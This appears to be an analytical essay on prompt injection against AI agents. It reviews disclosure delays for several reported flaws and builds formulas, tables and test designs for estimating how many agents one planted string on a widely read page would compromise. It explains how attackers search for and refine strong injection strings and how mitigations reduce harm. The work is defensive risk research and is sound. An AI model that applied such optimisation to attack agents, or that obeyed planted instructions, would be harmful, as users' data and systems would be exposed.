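In January 2026, a researcher reported that an attacker could take over public projects that used Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action by opening a single GitHub issue. Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Upstash took five days to fix the Context7 flaw described earlier. OpenAI took longer to fix ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT that needed no click from the user. Radware reported it on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed it, according to The Record's *openai fixes zero click shadowleak vulnerability*. Microsoft patched three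 flaws in Copilot Personal in August 2026, eight months after Varonis reported them, according to The Hacker News (2026). The victim had to click a crafted link to trigger those flaws, so a planted page alone would not have been enough.

These cases are not a random sample, since flaws that a company fixes are more likely to reach the news. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports that 67 vendors were told about injection flaws in email agents. Only 22 acknowledged the problem, and the flaws were still open at publication. *Takedown* (2025) describes 15 flaws in coding agents that were reported to vendors, who fixed two with public identifiers and dismissed some of the others as intended behaviour. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, describes a series of injection flaws from 2025, many of which vendors had not fixed within 90 or 120 days. For comparison, *SoK* (2026) puts the median time from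 report to fix for ordinary software flaws at 96 to 119 days in every year since 2016, in a sample of 1,417 advisories.

Nearly all of these reports came from researchers before any known attack, and a company might move faster if attackers were already using a string to steal its customers' data. A product fix is also more thorough than deleting one string, because it can block every string that relies on the same route, but it has to reach users. When a security firm showed that one malicious webpage could extract private chats from Meta's assistant Muse, Meta could repair its own service, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it has. A project that runs an old version of a coding tool stays exposed until its maintainers update. They may not know that they should, since according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the three companies paid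 for reports of agent hijacks and then kept quiet about the flaws.

A new model is a less certain remedy. The Arena's old attacks worked less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on its predecessor, but hundreds still succeeded. Training on known attacks can even backfire, as in the case Help Net Security describes. A filter rule that matches the exact string is quicker to deploy, but the attacker can try to evade it by changing a few words.

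### Reads, days and success rate

The harm from one planted string depends on how many agents receive it each day, how long it keeps working and how often it succeeds:

$$H = N\,T\,s,$$

where $H$ is the expected number of successful attacks, $N$ is the number of agent reads per day, $T$ is the number of days the string stays active and $s$ is its success rate per read. For example, a string that 1,000 agents read every day for seven days, with a success rate of 4%, produces 280 successful attacks.

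The objection that wide exposure shortens a string's life concerns $T$, which has two parts. Let $w$ be the share of reads that lead someone to report the string to a person who can stop it. The first report then takes $1/(Nw)$ days on average, and if the response takes another $D$ days,

$$T=\frac{1}{Nw}+D,\qquad H=s\left(\frac{1}{w}+ND\right).$$

With more readers, the first report comes sooner, but the average number of reads before it is still $1/w$. The harm done during the response grows in proportion to the number of readers. In the invented cases below, the response takes five days and the string works on 4% of reads.

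| Case | Reads per day | Reads per report | Days to first report | Days active | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 7 | 280 |
| Ten times the readers | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 2,080 |
| A tenth as many reports | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 25 | 1,000 |

With ten times as many readers, the string stays active for 5.2 days instead of 7, but there are still more than seven times as many successful attacks. If a string draws a tenth as many reports because agents neither warn about it nor mention what they did, it stays active for 25 days instead of 7.

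The formula counts successful attacks, so an agent that returns to the page every day can add several successes for the same user. It also leaves out instructions that stay in an agent's memory after $T$ ends. An attacker who has other strong strings can plant a new one after each removal, restarting the time to discovery.

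## How to estimate the risk from one widely read page

In the formula for the harm from a planted string, the success rate per read should be the rate for the string an attacker would plant. Published tests rarely report this rate because they either average over many strings or let the attacker write a new one for each task.

### A test for one string and many readers

The measurement has five steps:

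1. Collect candidate strings that all pursue the same goal, such as running one command. Take some from competitions and live websites, and let an automated attacker improve others against the agent.
2. Draw a sample of reading contexts that resembles the page's likely readers in their models, tasks and tools, and in the form in which the page reaches the model.
3. Run every string on every context.
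4. Pick the string with the highest success rate on one half of the contexts.
5. Report that string's rate on the other half, and publish the rates of all the other strings beside the average, to show how concentrated the successes are.

The rate from step 5 is what an attacker would achieve after testing as thoroughly as the researchers did. It tends to be a little lower than the rate of the best string, because the string that does best on half of the contexts isn't always the best overall. Johnson and colleagues did something similar, searching for a string on 25 user goals and testing it on 200 others, though with one model and one agent program.

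The candidates should include several wordings of each idea. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions and estimated how likely each version was to draw a harmful answer. On the open model Phi-4, rewording one question raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%. Some of that rise could be luck, since 19% is the highest of 25 estimates. But when the researchers sampled answers to the top-ranked rewordings directly, harmful ones did appear sooner. The study put direct questions to small models and did not test injections, but a test with one wording per idea could still miss a much stronger string.

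Realistic contexts are harder to collect than strings, but a developer can take them from its own records. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replay past user conversations with a new model before its release and count how often it misbehaves. They tested this on four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at real usage. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts.

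The same approach could supply contexts for an injection test if the developer inserted each candidate string into pages that users' agents had opened. The hard part would be imitating what the agent's tools return once the new model acts differently from the old one. Outsiders don't have the developer's records, but OpenAI reports that WildChat, a public collection of chats, also gave surprisingly accurate predictions. Because it contains chats, it would be less help with agents that browse or run commands.

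### How many runs it takes

With 50 strings and 200 contexts, step 3 takes 10,000 runs. Suppose they all fail. A string that works on a share $r$ of contexts fails on all 200 with probability $(1-r)^{200}$, which is 5% when $r$ is about 1.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a string that works on 1.5% of readers, or 300 agents out of 20,000.

The 1.5% limit also holds for the best of the 50 strings, because the test can have no successes only if that string fails all 200 of its attempts. Treating the result as 10,000 independent attempts would give a limit of 0.03%, which is fair for the average success rate but 50 times too low for the best string.

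Lowering the 1.5% takes more contexts, not more strings. Ruling out a string that works on a fraction $r$ of readers takes roughly $3/r$ contexts, or about 3,000 if $r$ is 0.1%. The contexts also have to differ in ways that affect whether a string works. If a team builds its 200 contexts from 20 tasks in ten settings each, and whether a string works depends only on the task, the test covers only 20 distinct cases. A string that fails on all of them could still work on 14% of tasks.

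Most strings in such a test will be useless, so researchers can save runs by dropping those that fail in all of the first 20 contexts. This first round takes 1,000 runs. A string that works on 30% of contexts has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing all 20, so it would rarely be dropped. Many strings that work 5% of the time would be dropped, which matters if no strong string exists. The shortened test also compares the weaker strings less precisely.

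### Why the winner needs new contexts

A string can win by luck, and its winning score then overstates its true rate. Suppose 50 strings all work on 5% of contexts, and the researchers try each one 20 times. A single string has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least four times. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

$$1-(1-0.016)^{50}\approx 55\%,$$

if their results are independent. More often than not, then, the researchers would report a best string with a rate of 20% or more, four times the truth. A larger test reduces the error without removing it. With 100 tries per string, there is still a 76% chance that some string appears to reach 10%.

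Testing the winning string on contexts that weren't used to choose it removes the selection bias. If every string works on 5% of contexts, the winner's expected rate on the new contexts is 5%. If the winner really works on 30%, its rate should stay near 30%. The researchers have to report this second result whatever it is. If they choose a different string because the winner did badly, the new contexts have become part of the selection.

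If an automated attacker improved a string on a context, that context can't serve as a new one for testing the string. Researchers should also split contexts by task, so that all versions of a task stay on the same side. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst cases among 70% of their reworded questions from the other 30%. But they divided the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 25 per question, so nearly every question must have had versions on both sides. Their result is therefore better evidence about new wordings of familiar questions than about new questions.

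Holding contexts back makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If the winning string succeeds on 30 of 100 new contexts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 40%. But by that stage a team has only one string to run, so it can test that string on several hundred new contexts.

### Forecasting the strings nobody tried

A test of 50 strings doesn't show what an attacker would find with 50,000. Jones and colleagues, whose experiments on dangerous-substance queries came up earlier, developed a way to extrapolate. They convert the probability $p$ that a query draws out the unwanted behaviour into a score,

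$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which spreads out very small probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores in a test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. These points often lie close to a straight line, and extending the line gives the score that one query in 10,000 or 100,000 would exceed.

In an invented test of 1,000 strings, the line gives a success rate of 1.1% for the best one in 100 and 6.6% for the best one in 1,000. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 raises the score by 0.5. If the line continues, the best of about 10,000 strings would work 19% of the time and the best of about 100,000 would work 37% of the time.

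Jones and colleagues mostly scored each query in a single setting, but in a second experiment they had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. For each prompt, they averaged the probability of a misaligned answer over ten multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power. Because the system prompt stays fixed while the questions vary, this average closely resembles a string's rate across reading contexts. On these averages, the straight-line method and the bell curve fitted to all the scores had similar errors. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from running commands as an agent, but the experiment suggests that such a forecast is at least possible for one text on many tasks.

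The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of input that produce the worst results later (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*). Schwarzer and Niekum used real user messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one set of messages, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

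A rare kind of input is the more serious problem for planted strings. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must keep a password secret, and made 0.32% of the prompts much stronger attacks than the rest. A test of 44 prompts usually includes none of these strong attacks, but 891 later prompts almost always include at least one. If the weak attacks carry no information about the strong ones, no method can use them to forecast the strong ones.

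The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had a similar rare event. One of its 464 participants wrote every text in the template cluster that covered 21 scenarios. A random sample of 50 participants would have included that person only about 11% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error by factors of about 60 and 14 in two artificial settings. They tried this on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and an attacker with a new idea could still use a kind of input that the training didn't cover.

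### What the forecasts assume about independence

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come independently from the same source as the test queries. They say they did not study attackers who adapt to the model. An attacker who revises partly successful strings will probably find a strong one sooner than the line predicts.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ queries succeeds, using $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the success probability of query $i$. The formula works for separate queries, but applying the average rate to many visits to one page gives the wrong answer, because all the visitors read the same string. In the concentrated world described earlier, where only five strings in 1,000 ever work, the formula puts the chance of at least one victim among 10,000 readers at nearly 100%. The true chance is 0.5% if the attacker picked the string at random.

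Other forecasts concern an attacker who keeps trying against the same target. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in $N$ tries from the share that succeed within a smaller number $n$. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, that these chances follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and that tries on the same request are independent. For large numbers of tries, this gives

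$$\text{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is small if many requests are nearly impossible to break. Suppose 40% of requests succeed within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The formula predicts 76% within 1,000 tries, whereas equal chances for every request would give over 99%. In their tests, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction. A simple baseline was off by 12.04.

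This is a good way to estimate the per-task search rate, but it doesn't measure how well one string works on many tasks. The independence assumption also needs care. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated tries as independent only while the prompt, the hidden context and every other source of variation stay fixed, and then averages over that variation. For a planted page, two agents' outcomes are therefore independent only once the string and both reading contexts are fixed.

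Researchers can also measure small probabilities without extrapolating. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. On Llama 3.1 8B, only 1.6% of harmful questions got a harmful answer when the model gave its most likely response, but 74% did at least once in 10,000 samples. The method needs the model's weights, so only the developer could use it on a closed model.

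### From a success rate to a number of agents

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in deployment by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure. A planted page needs a few more factors, because some agents never receive the string and others can't carry out the attacker's action. If $V$ is the number of agent visits while the string is online, $d$ the share of visits in which the model receives it, and $a$ the share of agents with the necessary permission, the expected number of compromised agents is

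$$V\,d\,a\sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of agents that run on model $i$ and $s_i$ is the string's success rate on that model, among agents that receive the text and could obey it.

The inputs in this example are invented. A page is visited once by each of 20,000 agents, and 60% of them receive the planted string. Of those 12,000 agents, 40% have the permission the attack needs, such as the right to run commands without asking. That leaves 4,800 agents, which run on three models.

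| Model | Share of agents | String's success rate | Agents that receive it and have permission | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 50% | 0.5% | 2,400 | 12 |
| Middle | 30% | 5% | 1,440 | 72 |
| Weakest | 20% | 30% | 960 | 288 |
| All | 100% | 7.75% | 4,800 | 372 |

The estimate is 372 compromised agents out of 4,800. Applying the strongest model's 0.5% attack success rate to all 4,800 would give an estimate of 24. The weakest model runs a fifth of the agents but accounts for 77% of the compromised ones.

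The next table varies one input at a time over an invented but plausible range, keeping the others fixed, to show which matters most.

| Input | Range | Compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 10,000–30,000 | 186–558 |
| Share that receive the string | 40–80% | 248–496 |
| Share with the permission | 20–60% | 186–558 |
| Success rate on the strongest model | 0.1–2% | 362–408 |
| Success rate on the middle model | 1–15% | 314–516 |
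| Success rate on the weakest model | 3–60% | 113–660 |

The success rate on the weakest model adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. A developer can count visits and permissions in its own logs, but the success rate depends on how good a string the attacker finds, and a published average may be many times too low. The estimate is more sensitive to the other inputs, however. Halving the visits, the share that receive the string or the share with permission halves the result, while halving the weakest model's success rate reduces it by 39%.

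The strongest model's rate has little effect on the estimate, even though half of the agents run on that model. Raising the rate from 0.5% to 2% adds only 36 victims. Developers usually publish results for their newest models, so public data may be most detailed for the model that contributes least to the estimate.

Chance adds comparatively little uncertainty. If the attack succeeded or failed independently on each visit, the number of victims would typically fall within about 20 of 372. But if the 30% came from a test on 100 new contexts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 40%, and that range alone would put the estimate between about 290 and 470.

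The calculation also assumes that agents are equally likely to have the permission whichever model they run on. If 80% of agents on the weakest model have it, perhaps because hobbyists run that model without restrictions, and 30% of other agents do, the overall share is still 40%, but the number of victims rises to 639. If 10% of agents on the weakest model and 47.5% of the others have it, the number falls to about 172. The first column of the sensitivity table is the same in both cases. An estimate should therefore use each model's own permission rate where the data exist.

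### When the string works but the attack fails

Dziemian and colleagues argue that training models to resist injections isn't enough. They call for systems that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted input from controlling their actions. Both measures reduce the number of victims without making the model harder to fool.

Limiting permissions reduces $a$ because the planted command fails even if the model obeys it. If developers cut the share of agents with the permission from 40% to 10%, the estimate falls from 372 to 93. If they remove the permission only from agents on the weakest model, a fifth of the total, it falls to 84. A confirmation prompt works less well, since some users approve requests without reading them. If every agent asked for confirmation and users approved 70% of the malicious requests, 260 agents would still be compromised.

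Isolating untrusted text reduces $d$. For example, one model with no tools could read the page and return only a value of a fixed type, such as a price or a date. A second model, which has the tools, would receive that value but not the planted instruction. If half of the agents that now receive the string worked this way, the estimate would fall to 186. The string might still make the first model return a false price, which might then reach the user.

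Because no wording can make an agent run a command it isn't able to run, these reductions also apply to strings nobody has found yet, which training against known injections may miss.

But the attacker can switch to a milder goal, such as getting agents to follow a link. If 95% of agents can follow links and the string works as often for this as for theft, 884 would be redirected. An estimate for theft therefore doesn't cover the page's other uses, and each goal needs its own permission and success rates.

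### Questions to ask about a published rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on jailbreaks often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Before applying a rate to a widely read page, a reader should ask:

- What counts as one attempt, and what is the total?
- How many tries did the attacker have, and could the text change between them?
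- Who wrote the strings, and does the average include their failed drafts?
- Did the researchers try the winning string on tasks that played no part in choosing it?
- How do the successes divide among the strings? If only the average is available, the rerun rate for successful strings gives a partial answer.
- Which models, agent programs and page formats did the test include, and how closely do they match the page's readers?
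- Did the text reach the model in every run, and did the agent have permission to do what it asked? If not, multiplying by $d$ or $a$ counts those failures twice.
- What counted as success, and how often was the judge wrong on each model? Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because its mistakes run in different directions, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other.
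- If the rate is zero, how many different contexts does it cover?
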